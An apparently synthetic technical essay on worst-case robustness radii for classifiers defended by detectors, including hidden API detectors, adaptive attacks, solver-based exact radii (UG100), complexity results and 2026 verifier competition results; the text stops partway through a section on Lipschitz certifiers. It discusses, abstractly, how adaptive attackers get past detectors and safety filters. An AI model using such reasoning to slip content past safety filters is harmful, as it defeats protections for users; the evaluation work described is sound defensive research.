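# Worst-case robustness radii for systems defended by a detector that cannot be inspected

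## What a robustness radius is when a system can also reject inputs

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a camera frame "stop sign" or "speed limit 60". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to the input, often too small for a person to see, can make such a network give the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A system's robustness radius for a particular input is the size of the smallest change to that input that makes the system fail.

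Many systems pair the classifier with a detector, which accepts or rejects each input. If the detector rejects an input, the system returns no label and a fallback takes over. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, mention as examples human review for moderated images, a second identity check at a face-recognition gate and a safe stop for a self-driving car. A wrong label does less harm if the system withholds it than if the system acts on it, so a detector changes what counts as failure and therefore changes the radius. The detector may also be a rented service, reached through an API (an interface for other programs), whose vendor hides its weights and code. Hiding them does not change the radius, but it limits what anyone other than the vendor can establish about it.

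### Perturbations, distances and errors

In this section, f is the classifier, x is the original (clean) input, y is its correct label, and x′ is the altered input. The perturbation is the change from x to x′, and d(x, x′) is its size under some stated distance. For images, the usual distances are norms, such as the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 0.4 in the l-infinity norm lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.4. For text, a natural distance is the number of changed tokens, which are the words or word fragments that a language model reads.

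A radius means little unless we specify how distance is measured. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.4 is a perturbation of size 0.4 in the l-infinity norm and 11.2 in the l2 norm. Norms also don't capture everything an attacker might do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that an attacker confined to small norms is a highly limited model of real threats. They keep it because it is well defined, and because a system that fails against such an attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. This argument can only support the conclusion that a system is vulnerable. A large radius in the l2 norm does not imply safety against an attacker with a different constraint.

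"Wrong" also needs a definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had compared the answer f(x′) with three different things: the classifier's earlier answer f(x), the correct label of the original input, and the correct label of the altered input. The choice can greatly change the radius. Suppose that moving an input by 2 units changes its correct label, and that the classifier switches to the new label at exactly that point. The classifier always matches the altered input's correct label, so its radius is infinite by that comparison, but it is 2 by either of the others.

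Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the classifier's output with the altered input's own correct label, and in principle they seem right. All three comparisons agree if the classifier labels x correctly and small changes don't alter the correct label. But as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, correct labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable, so the workable choice is the original label y. This is harmless for faint noise on a photograph but riskier for text, where changing one word can change what a sentence asks for.

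### The radius without detection and the radius with it

With those choices made, the radius of a classifier on its own is

R(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ y }.

Here "inf" is the infimum, the largest number that no distance in the set falls below. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition in nearly the same form. The definition needs an infimum because there may be no smallest perturbation that causes an error. For example, a classifier might err at every distance above 1 but not at 1 or below, and its radius is still 1. If no input fools the classifier, the radius is infinite. If the classifier already mislabels x, then x′ = x belongs to the set and the radius is zero.

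Some papers, including *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), instead measure the distance to any change of label, whether or not the original label was right. The two versions coincide for inputs that the classifier labels correctly. For inputs it labels incorrectly, Zhao's version can give a positive radius, which measures the stability of the wrong answer but offers little reassurance to someone relying on the system.

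Many detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) describes a system that returns the classifier's answer if a certainty score M(x) is at least t, and "don't know" otherwise. Raising t makes the detector reject more inputs, so a radius with detection is always defined for a particular threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classifiers trained on adversarial examples label more than half of adversarial inputs correctly. Rejecting inputs because someone has altered them would therefore throw away many right answers, so the paper proposes rejecting inputs that the classifier will get wrong.

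The radius with detection follows the same thought. An altered input counts against the system only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector lets it through:

R_det(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ y and the detector accepts x′ },

provided that the classifier labels x correctly and the detector accepts x. Otherwise R_det(x) = 0.

This is the distance at which an input stops meeting the condition set by Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A system is robust on x up to a distance ε, in Tramèr's definition, if it classifies the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbed input within ε. An input with a radius with detection above ε passes, and one with a radius below ε fails. The share that passes is the robust accuracy with detection at ε. (How best to summarise radii over many inputs is a separate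 question, since they can differ widely.)

Without the clause that sets R_det(x) to zero, a detector that rejects every input would get a perfect score. It never lets a wrong answer through, so the set of accepted errors is empty and its infimum is infinite. Zhang and colleagues meet the same difficulty with their own definition, which requires only that a detector reject every label-changing perturbation up to a stated size. They point out that a detector that always rejects satisfies this definition with a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate inputs rejected) of 1, so they report the false-positive rate next to the detection rate. Tramèr instead addresses the problem within the definition, where the zero rule gives the always-rejecting system a radius of zero on every input.

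The rule makes a difference only for clean inputs that the detector rejects. If the classifier mislabels x and the detector accepts it, x is already an accepted error at distance zero.

On a clean input that the system accepts and labels correctly, R_det(x) is at least as large as R(x), because the detector can only shrink the set of failures. On a clean input that the detector rejects, R_det(x) is zero, even if the classifier alone has a large radius. Adding a detector therefore helps on some inputs and hurts on others, and whether it helps overall depends on how often it rejects clean inputs.

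### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are points on a number line that starts at 0, with the clean input at 0. The classifier is right at every point below 1 and wrong from 1 onwards. The detector rejects every point from 1 up to but not including 3, and accepts all the others.

Without the detector, the nearest misclassified input is at distance 1, so R = 1. The detector rejects the misclassified inputs at distances between 1 and 3. The nearest one it accepts is at distance 3, so adding the detector triples the radius to R_det = 3 without changing the classifier.

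Suppose the detector has a gap between 1.5 and 1.6, where it accepts inputs. The radius with detection, R_det, drops from 3 to 1.5, even though the detector still catches 95% of the stretch between 1 and 3, because a worst-case measure depends on the nearest gap, however narrow. If the detector instead has no gap but also rejects the clean input at 0, R_det is zero.

Finally, suppose the detector rejects everything at distances from 0.2 up to 3, including many points that the classifier would have labelled correctly. R_det is still 3, because the definition doesn't penalize rejecting a barely altered input as long as the detector accepts the exact original. This makes R_det an odd measure for a self-driving car, which may need to read a slightly dirty sign.

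Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, show that the problem arises in practice. They tested an existing defence, CCAT, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, with perturbations of up to 0.4 in the l-infinity norm. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean test images and reached 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the permitted size. A user with slightly noisy images might therefore have far more than 1.82% of them rejected.

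Their remedy is to count rejection as an error for small perturbations and allow it for larger ones. Given a maximum size ε and a fraction α between 0 and 1, the system must give the right answer up to size αε, and between αε and ε it may either give the right answer or reject. At α = 0 this is robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy, in which rejection never helps. Plotting the result for every α gives a curve. In the example on the line, with ε = 2.5, the original detector starts rejecting at 1 and passes for every α below 0.4. The detector that starts rejecting at 0.2 passes only for α below 0.08. R_det is 3 in both cases, so the curve shows a difference that R_det does not. It seems sensible to report at least one point of the curve above α = 0 wherever rejection has a drawback.

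### Certificates bound the radius from below, attacks from above

Defining a radius is much easier than computing one. Carlini and colleagues observe that worst-case robustness can often be computed in theory, for instance by trying every permitted perturbation, but that this is usually intractable in practice. Exact verification is computationally hard even for fairly simple kinds of network, so people usually obtain bounds on the radius instead.

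An attack gives an upper bound on the radius. If someone produces an altered input at distance 3.4 that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, the radius with detection cannot exceed 3.4. Checking this takes one query, however the attacker found the input. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size causes failure, so it gives a lower bound. A certificate at 2 and an attack at 3.4 together place the radius between 2 and 3.4.

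One example proves that a failure exists, but ruling out failures requires showing that none exists at any point in a region, which usually contains infinitely many points. A failed attack therefore does not certify robustness, even weakly. As Zhao notes, the system may be robust, or the search may have missed a better perturbation. Random testing can also miss failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, but those odds don't apply to an attacker who searches deliberately.

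Certificates have the opposite weakness, since a method may be unable to prove a radius that the system really has. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares, for ten MNIST images, lower bounds on the radius from a family of certification methods with upper bounds from projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack bounds. These results are old and the sample is tiny, so they are weak evidence about current methods. Still, a certified radius of 0.02 and a successful attack at 0.1 can both be correct for the same input. Formal verification can close the gap. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues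 (2017) used it to construct adversarial examples and prove that no smaller ones exist.

The distance to an altered input that fools the classifier is an upper bound on R(x), but it is an upper bound on R_det(x) only if the detector accepts that input. In the example on the line, the point at 1 fools the classifier but the detector rejects it, so it gives no upper bound on R_det(x). If the system accepts and correctly labels the clean input, R_det(x) is never smaller than R(x), whatever the detector does on other inputs. A lower bound on R(x) certified for the classifier alone is therefore also a lower bound on R_det(x). On the line this bound is 1, while R_det(x) is 3, because the certificate doesn't account for the inputs the detector rejects.

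### Adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker designs inputs against the whole defended system, detector included. This attacker does not need a separate, smaller radius, because the definition already covers every x′, including inputs that only the best-informed attacker would try. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a certificate covering every perturbation up to a given size holds however the attacker produced the perturbation.

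The quality of an attack bound depends on whether the attack adapts to the detector. In the line example, an attacker who ignores the detector and looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier finds the point at 1. The detector rejects that point, so the attack fails. An adaptive attacker looks for a point that is both misclassified and accepted, and finds the one at 3. The radius with detection is 3 in both cases, but an evaluator who ran only the first attack would have no upper bound on it and might be tempted to report that the system withstood everything.

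Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is also inadequate, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines the papers and source code of thirteen published defences, forms hypotheses about why each might fail, and builds new attacks based on them. It argues that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation, not that the underlying techniques are worthless. An attack bound therefore depends on the effort put into breaking the system as well as on the system itself.

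### Who knows what

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, so this category includes adaptive attacks. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a cloud-hosted model can. These outputs may be labels alone or include confidence scores. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know a model's architecture but not its weights, for example.

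The same distinctions apply to defenders, although researchers often take the defender's knowledge for granted. Zhang and colleagues assume that whoever installs the detector has full access to the classifier, and they call this natural where the model's owner runs the service, even if outside users see only its answers. A company that rents its detector through an API may know its own classifier completely but can only query the detector. An outside evaluator may only be able to query the combined system. An attacker may have less to work with than either, or much more, such as a leaked copy of the detector or help from someone who built it.

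Defenders would be unwise to assume that the attacker has less. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and queries reveal nothing about it. A password-like key can meet both conditions, but a detector's weights probably meet neither. The owner would have to train a new detector after a leak, and every answer shows which side of the accept-reject boundary an input lies on.

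These differences in access do not change the radius, which depends on the classifier, the detector, the threshold, the input and the chosen distance. If the vendor changes the threshold, the customer has a different system with a different radius, possibly without being told. Access determines which bounds a party can compute. The company with the rented detector can obtain a valid lower bound for the pair by certifying its own classifier with white-box methods and sending the clean input to the detector once to check that it passes. Proving a larger bound by relying on the detector to reject attacks requires knowledge about the detector. Queries alone can confirm any attack that someone supplies. They can also support a certificate under special arrangements such as randomised smoothing, in which the system decides by majority over many noisy copies of an input.

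A robustness guarantee against white-box attackers also covers black-box attackers, as Carlini and colleagues note, but a system that withstands queries may still fail against an attacker who has the weights. If an evaluator with 10,000 queries finds no failure below distance 5, that result holds only for the evaluator's method and that number of queries. If the evaluator finds a failure at 5, the robustness radius is at most 5, and a better-informed attacker may still succeed at 2.

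### Safety filters

Some detectors, such as safety filters, look for harmful content rather than guarding a classifier against odd inputs. The content might be a request for help with a weapon or an image that breaks a platform's rules. Flagging it is the correct answer, and the filter fails when a harmful input is no longer flagged. Massena and colleagues define a general radius for any precisely stated failure criterion as the smallest perturbation size at which the criterion can be met. For a harmful input x, the filter's radius is therefore the infimum of d(x, x′) over all x′ that the filter lets pass, and it is zero if x already gets through.

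The only error that counts here is a harmful input that passes the filter. This resembles malware detection, where, as Carlini and colleagues note, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. They add that the attacker then need not keep the change small, provided the altered program still does its damage. Similarly, an altered input that passes a filter counts as an error only if it is still harmful. If someone replaces the one dangerous word in a request and the filter passes the result, the filter has made no mistake, but a definition based on the original label records a failure. This problem can arise when distance is counted in tokens. Certificates remain valid because they rule out all escapes, harmful or not, but an attack bound requires checking that the successful input still asks for something harmful.

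The change of meaning also removes a safeguard against systems that reject everything. A classifier with a detector that rejects every input gets a radius of zero, because the radius is set to zero on rejected clean inputs. A safety filter that flags every input is correct on all harmful ones, so the zero rule never applies and its radius is always infinite. The radius is measured only on harmful inputs, so it doesn't reflect the false positives that make such a filter useless. A safety filter's radius is therefore uninformative unless it is reported with the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

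## Small networks whose exact radii have been computed

If a network is small and its weights are available, a solver can find the exact radius for an input instead of bounding it. Marro and Lombardi (2023) did this for about 4,500 images in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* and released the results as the UG100 dataset. For each image, the dataset contains the nearest adversarial example the solver found and those that ordinary attacks found, so anyone can measure how far an attack bound lies above the true radius. The networks have no detector, but they are a useful first case because they show how much computation an exact answer takes when nothing about the system is hidden.

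### From a network to an optimisation problem

A ReLU network alternates between taking weighted sums of its current numbers and applying ReLU(s) = max(s, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives each label a score, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Weighted sums are linear, and solvers can quickly minimise a distance under linear constraints. The ReLUs make the minimisation difficult because each one follows one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones.

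Suppose the input is a single number x between −4 and 4, the clean input is 0, and the score of the right label exceeds the score of the wrong label by

m(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(−x − 1).

The classifier fails once m(x) falls to zero. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. With the first on and the second off, m(x) = 3 − x, which reaches zero at x = 3. With the first off and the second on, m(x) = 5 + 2x, which reaches zero at x = −2.5. With both off, m(x) stays at 3. They cannot both be on, since x would have to be above 0 and below −1. Each combination is an easy linear problem, and the exact radius is 2.5, the smallest distance at which m(x) reaches zero.

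An attack that follows the slope of m would probably miss the nearest failure. Moving right from 0 lowers m immediately, while moving left changes nothing until x passes −1, so the attack goes right and stops at 3. That is a real failure, but it is 20% further away than the nearest one, and no small step from 3 would reveal this. The search is non-convex, so the best point in a neighbourhood need not be the best overall.

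A mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, covers all the combinations at once. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use the standard encoding. For a ReLU with input s and output z, one first works out limits l and u that s cannot leave for any permitted input. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and z = s. If u is at most 0, it is always off and z = 0. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and the program gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

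z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

The constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, because a = 1 forces z = s and a = 0 forces z = 0. The solver then looks for the smallest t for which changing each input coordinate by at most t can make a chosen wrong label score at least as high as the right one. The smallest t over all wrong labels is the exact radius in the l-infinity norm.

Each undecided ReLU splits the problem into two cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty give about a million, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. Solvers avoid checking most of these by using branch and bound. They let each ReLU's binary variable a take fractional values, which produces an easier "relaxed" problem whose optimum is never larger than the true one. If a branch's relaxed optimum exceeds the distance of a known adversarial example, the solver discards that branch.

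This works well only if the relaxed problem resembles the real one. In the example, the first ReLU's input ranges from −4 to 4, and at x = 0 the relaxed constraints allow outputs up to 2, while the true output is 0. A smaller range helps. If x could move by at most 0.9, the second ReLU would always be off and only the first would need a branch. Larger perturbations therefore tend to make a network harder to verify, as do more neurons.

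### A Boolean formula written as a network

Better solvers could in principle make exact radii cheap for every network, but there are strong theoretical reasons to doubt that they will. The main one is a link to Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark called SAT ReLU that turns such formulas into ReLU networks, with one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. A small network of this kind can encode the two-clause formula

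(a or b) and (not a or not b),

which is true when exactly one of a and b is true.

Let the inputs a and b be numbers from 0 to 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause gets the penalty ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if both variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. The second gets ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both are true and 0 if at least one is false. Both penalties are zero for a satisfying assignment, but they are also zero at a = b = ½, which is not an assignment. Each variable therefore gets its own penalty, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for a and likewise for b, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

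The classifier outputs "yes" if the total penalty is below ½ and "no" otherwise. At the clean input (½, ½), the clause penalties are 0 and the two variable penalties are ½ each, so the total is 1 and the output is "no". At (1, 0), the total is 0 and the output is "yes". This point is an adversarial example at distance ½ in the l-infinity norm, and it is also a satisfying assignment.

The formula "a and not a" is unsatisfiable. Its clause penalties, ReLU(1 − a) and ReLU(a), add up to at least 1 whatever a is, so the classifier never answers "yes". The same is true of every unsatisfiable formula. Some clause is false at the assignment nearest to the inputs, and moving away from that assignment adds at least as much in variable penalties as it removes from the clause's penalty. An attack on the network can therefore succeed only if the formula is satisfiable. A fast method of attacking every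 ReLU network would also decide satisfiability quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to do that. The SAT ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables, and hence up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible assignments.

### Attack, proof and robust training

Computer scientists sort problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence is hard. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Satisfiability is the classic example, and most researchers believe it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

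Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. A "yes" answer can be checked by running the network once on the altered input. Earlier work had shown that proving general linear properties of ReLU networks is equally hard, and their proof shows that the special case of robustness is no easier. The result covers the l2 and l-infinity norms, among others.

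Deciding whether a network has no adversarial example is coNP-complete. An attacker who finds an adversarial example can present it as proof, which can be checked quickly. Short proofs of robustness exist for all robust networks only if NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt. Particular networks may still have short proofs, but a defender whose system is robust may have no evidence that can be checked as quickly.

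Training is harder still, at least formally. An attacker has to find only one perturbation that works, but a defender who trains for robustness has to find weights that keep the label the same under every small perturbation. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such weights is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if algorithms could get the answer to any NP question in one step. Under a widely held conjecture, even instant answers to NP problems would not make the hardest problems in this class easy.

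Approximating the radius is also hard. In the construction above, the radius is at most ½ if the formula is satisfiable and infinite if it is not, so an algorithm guaranteed to get within any fixed factor of the radius would also decide satisfiability. Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved a related limit for the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest adversarial perturbation, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

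These worst-case results all show that some networks are hard, but the proofs use networks chosen for convenience, which training might never produce. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge this and mention restricted kinds of classifier for which polynomial-time attacks or proofs exist. They still conjecture that the gap between attack and robust training matters in practice, partly because new defences so often fail soon after publication. That pattern fits the theorem, but it has other possible explanations, some of which they list. For example, an attacker can work on one input at a time, while a defender has to protect a large part of the input space. The theorems are good evidence that no method will compute every radius efficiently. They give little evidence of how much computation a particular trained network needs, which can only be found by trying.

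### What UG100 measured

Marro and Lombardi drew about 2,300 test images each from MNIST (digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs). For each dataset, they trained three network architectures in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with pruning and an additional loss term for the ReLUs. The resulting nine networks per dataset had roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

The researchers first ran six published attacks and a seventh that adds random noise on every image, and kept the nearest adversarial example they found. They then ran MIPVerify, a solver-based tool that can find the nearest adversarial example and prove that no other is nearer. The whole process, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, or about five years on a single processor core, which averages slightly more than one core-hour for each pair of image and network. A second run of the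 attacks alone, with faster settings, took about eight hours on one ordinary machine.

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overestimate of the distance, strong settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Mean overestimate, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Images with an error below 1/255, strong settings | 79.81% | 98.40% |
| R², strong settings | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Images left out because the solver did not prove an optimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |

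The attacks came close to the true distance on average, and the faster settings did almost as well as the strong ones. An error of 1/255 is one brightness step in an 8-bit pixel. The high CIFAR10 figure in that row is less impressive than it looks because the distances are short. In the plot for one CIFAR10 network with standard training, they reach only about 0.03, or fewer than eight steps.

R² is the share of the variation in the true distances that is explained by a straight line fitted to the attack distances. An attack that always returned exactly twice the true distance would have an R² of 1, so R² does not measure how close the two distances are. A line fitted on inputs whose exact radii are available can be used to correct attack results for other inputs. The corrected number is only an estimate, and unlike the attack distance, it may fall below the true radius. CLEVER, a popular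 score that samples slopes of the network near an input and extrapolates to the steepest, also gives only an estimate. It estimates a lower bound on the radius but does not guarantee one, as Siedel, Gupta and Morozov point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2024).

The choice of attacks seems to matter more than their number. On MNIST, three of the seven attacks alone gave an R² of 0.988, and dropping the noise and the simplest gradient attack made almost no difference. Implementation also matters. Siedel and colleagues found that some attacks in a widely used software toolbox continued to the largest permitted perturbation instead of stopping when the label changed. Such an attack may be adequate for testing robustness at one fixed perturbation size, but it gives a needlessly loose bound on the radius.

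Marro and Lombardi, like Zhao, measure the distance to any change of label, even when the original label is wrong. The CIFAR10 networks with standard training classified only 48% to 56% of test images correctly, so the distances in UG100 do not necessarily measure protection for correct answers. The definition does not affect the comparison of attacks with the solver.

### The inputs that the solver did not finish

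The averages in the table exclude images for which MIPVerify did not reach a proven optimum. These images are unlikely to be a random sample. They probably have many undecided ReLUs, which give the search more combinations to check, and the attacks may well have done worse on them too.

If the average overestimate on the missing images were 20%, the overall average would rise to about 6% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR10. It would reach 10% if the average overestimate on those images were about 50%. The claim that attacks are close on average for these networks therefore looks fairly safe. The claim that their error is predictable is weaker, because R² describes only the images that the solver finished, and a modest number of badly overestimated radii could lower it considerably. It would have been better to keep the missing images and report the lower and upper bounds that the solver had reached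 when it stopped.

The networks are also a selected sample. Marro and Lombardi kept them small and shallow because solver times rise steeply with size and depth, and they are much less accurate than good classifiers for the same images. Radii also vary from one training run to another, and nine networks per dataset can capture only part of that variation. It is unknown whether a 4% error would hold for a network with a thousand times as many parameters, and the exact method cannot be used to find out because computing the exact radii would take too much computation.

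Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not carry over to other defended models, and there are specific reasons to expect problems when the defense is a detector. In the number-line example from the previous section, where R = 1 and R_det = 3, correcting the result of an attack on the classifier alone by a few percent leaves the estimate near 1, far below R_det. An attack on the classifier and detector together can instead overestimate the radius. In the version with a narrow gap at 1.5, an attack that misses the gap returns 3, twice the true radius. How often this happens depends on the shape of the detector's accepted region, and UG100 contains no information about that shape. Fitting a new line for defended systems would require exact radii with detection, which nobody outside the vendor can compute for a hidden detector.

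### Adding a detector to the program

If the detector's weights are available, the program is simple to extend. Suppose the detector is a ReLU network that computes a score g(x′) and accepts the input if the score is at most τ. The extended program encodes the detector's ReLUs in the same way as the classifier's and adds the constraint g(x′) ≤ τ. The solver then minimises the distance over inputs that are both misclassified and accepted. This minimum distance is the radius with detection, provided that the system accepts and correctly labels the clean input. Each undecided ReLU in the detector adds one more branch.

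In the one-number example with m(x), the classifier fails at 3 and above and at −2.5 and below. Suppose the detector's score is ReLU(−x) and its threshold is 2, so that it rejects everything below −2. It then rejects all the failures on the left, and the radius grows from 2.5 to 3. If the vendor loosens the threshold to 2.7, the detector accepts the failures from −2.7 to −2.5, and the radius drops back to 2.5.

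The SAT ReLU networks already have this form. Their first output shows whether the clauses hold, and their second turns positive for inputs that are not proper assignments. A solver has to satisfy a condition on each output, just as an adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. Adding a detector does not make the attack problem harder in the formal sense either, as long as the detector runs in polynomial time, because one can still check a successful attack quickly. (A detector that solves a hard problem of its own for each input is different, and Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack is one.)

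If the detector is hidden, nobody outside the vendor can write the constraint g(x′) ≤ τ. Without it, the only lower bound available is the classifier's own radius, which is 2.5 in the example. A query at 3 shows that the detector accepts that point, so the radius with detection lies between 2.5 and 3. Raising the lower bound to 3 would require knowing that the detector rejects every point between −3 and −2.5, and querying some of these points does not show whether it rejects the others.

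An evaluator cannot query every permitted input. Changing each pixel of a 28 by 28 image by at most one brightness step gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, different images. The evaluator might instead train a copy of the detector on its answers and put the copy into the program. The optimum would then be the exact radius of a system with the copied detector. This could suggest where to attack the real system, but it would prove nothing about that system's radius.

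Even when the weights are available, the detector may be too large to analyze. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes small text classifiers that could, according to their designers, act as filters in front of a bigger system. Each has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and reads a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model produces from a sentence. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box in this 30-dimensional space that encloses rewordings of one sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so it gives no guarantee for a rewording that the model maps outside the box.

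### How far verifiers had got by 2026

Most verification tools test a fixed distance ε instead of computing the radius directly. They try either to prove that no adversarial example lies within ε or to find one, and repeating the test with different values of ε narrows down the radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which are exact but need exponential time in the worst case, from incomplete ones, which are faster but give approximate bounds. The best current tools combine the two, using the fast bounds to discard branches of the search.

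VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for such tools, had its seventh round in July 2026. The organisers ran every entry on rented machines of equal cost and allowed at most six hours in total for each set of tasks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored nothing. The results for the four highest-scoring tools in the main track are as follows.

| Tool | Score | Properties proven | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
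|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

These tools handle far larger networks than those in UG100, but they still leave many robustness questions unresolved. One set of competition tasks came from six image networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on all 60,000 robustness questions for these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 (4.99%) timed out.

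Timeouts were more common on some networks than on others, which makes the networks harder to compare. On CIFAR10 with perturbations of up to 2/255 in the l-infinity norm, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of test images for one network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the second, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified score. Networks that were not trained to be easy to verify usually time out more often. Melis and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples tends to produce networks that withstand attacks but are hard to verify.

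Another weakness of competition results is that most tasks have no independently known correct answer. A counterexample can be checked by running the network, but the organisers generally have no similar check for a claim that a network is robust. Troxell and colleagues therefore built tasks whose answers follow from how they constructed the networks. In one construction, the ReLUs come in pairs with inputs γ + w·(x′ − x) and γ − w·(x′ − x), where γ is a positive number and w a list of weights. These inputs always add up to 2γ, so at least one is positive and the two ReLUs cannot both be off. A verifier that considers each ReLU separately has to do much more work to rule out that case. Two of the five verifiers proved 13 and 14 of the 14 tasks of this type within ten minutes each, two others proved 2 and 6, and the last could not process the networks.

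For a second construction, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact radius of a small network with the mixed-integer program and then ran each verifier with an ε just below it. All 31 of these tasks were robust, but the five verifiers each proved only 19 to 27 of them. With ε at 0.999 times the exact radius, several verifiers reported an adversarial example where none exists. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, the small constraint violations that software ignores because computers round numbers.

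False claims of robustness are more dangerous, and these also occurred. When ε was above the exact radius, so that an adversarial example certainly existed, a bug led one popular verifier to report some networks as robust. The developers have since fixed it. The bug affected specifications with several alternative ways to fail, such as "label 1 wins, or label 2 wins". The specification for a classifier with a detector also has this form, with the added condition that the detector accepts.

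The 2026 competition tightened its rules on tolerances. In earlier years, a counterexample could slightly violate the limits on the input, and two tools could give contradictory answers that both counted as correct. The altered input must now satisfy the limits exactly. A tool whose counterexample relies on a small tolerance in the network's output keeps its points, but that counterexample cannot be used to prove another tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues also want tools to supply checkable proofs of robustness in the longer term. The new version of the competition's specification language allows several networks in one property, so a classifier and a detector with available weights could now be entered as a pair.

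### A certifier that approved some outputs at any radius

Some certifiers avoid the search by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Leino and colleagues published a training method and a certifier of this type. For the winning label j and each other label i, the certifier uses a limit L on how much the difference between their scores can change per unit of l2 distance. If label j leads label i by more than ε·L, no perturbation of size ε can put i ahead. For example, if the lead is 3 and L is 2, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can put i ahead. The check is fast because the limits are computed only once for each network.

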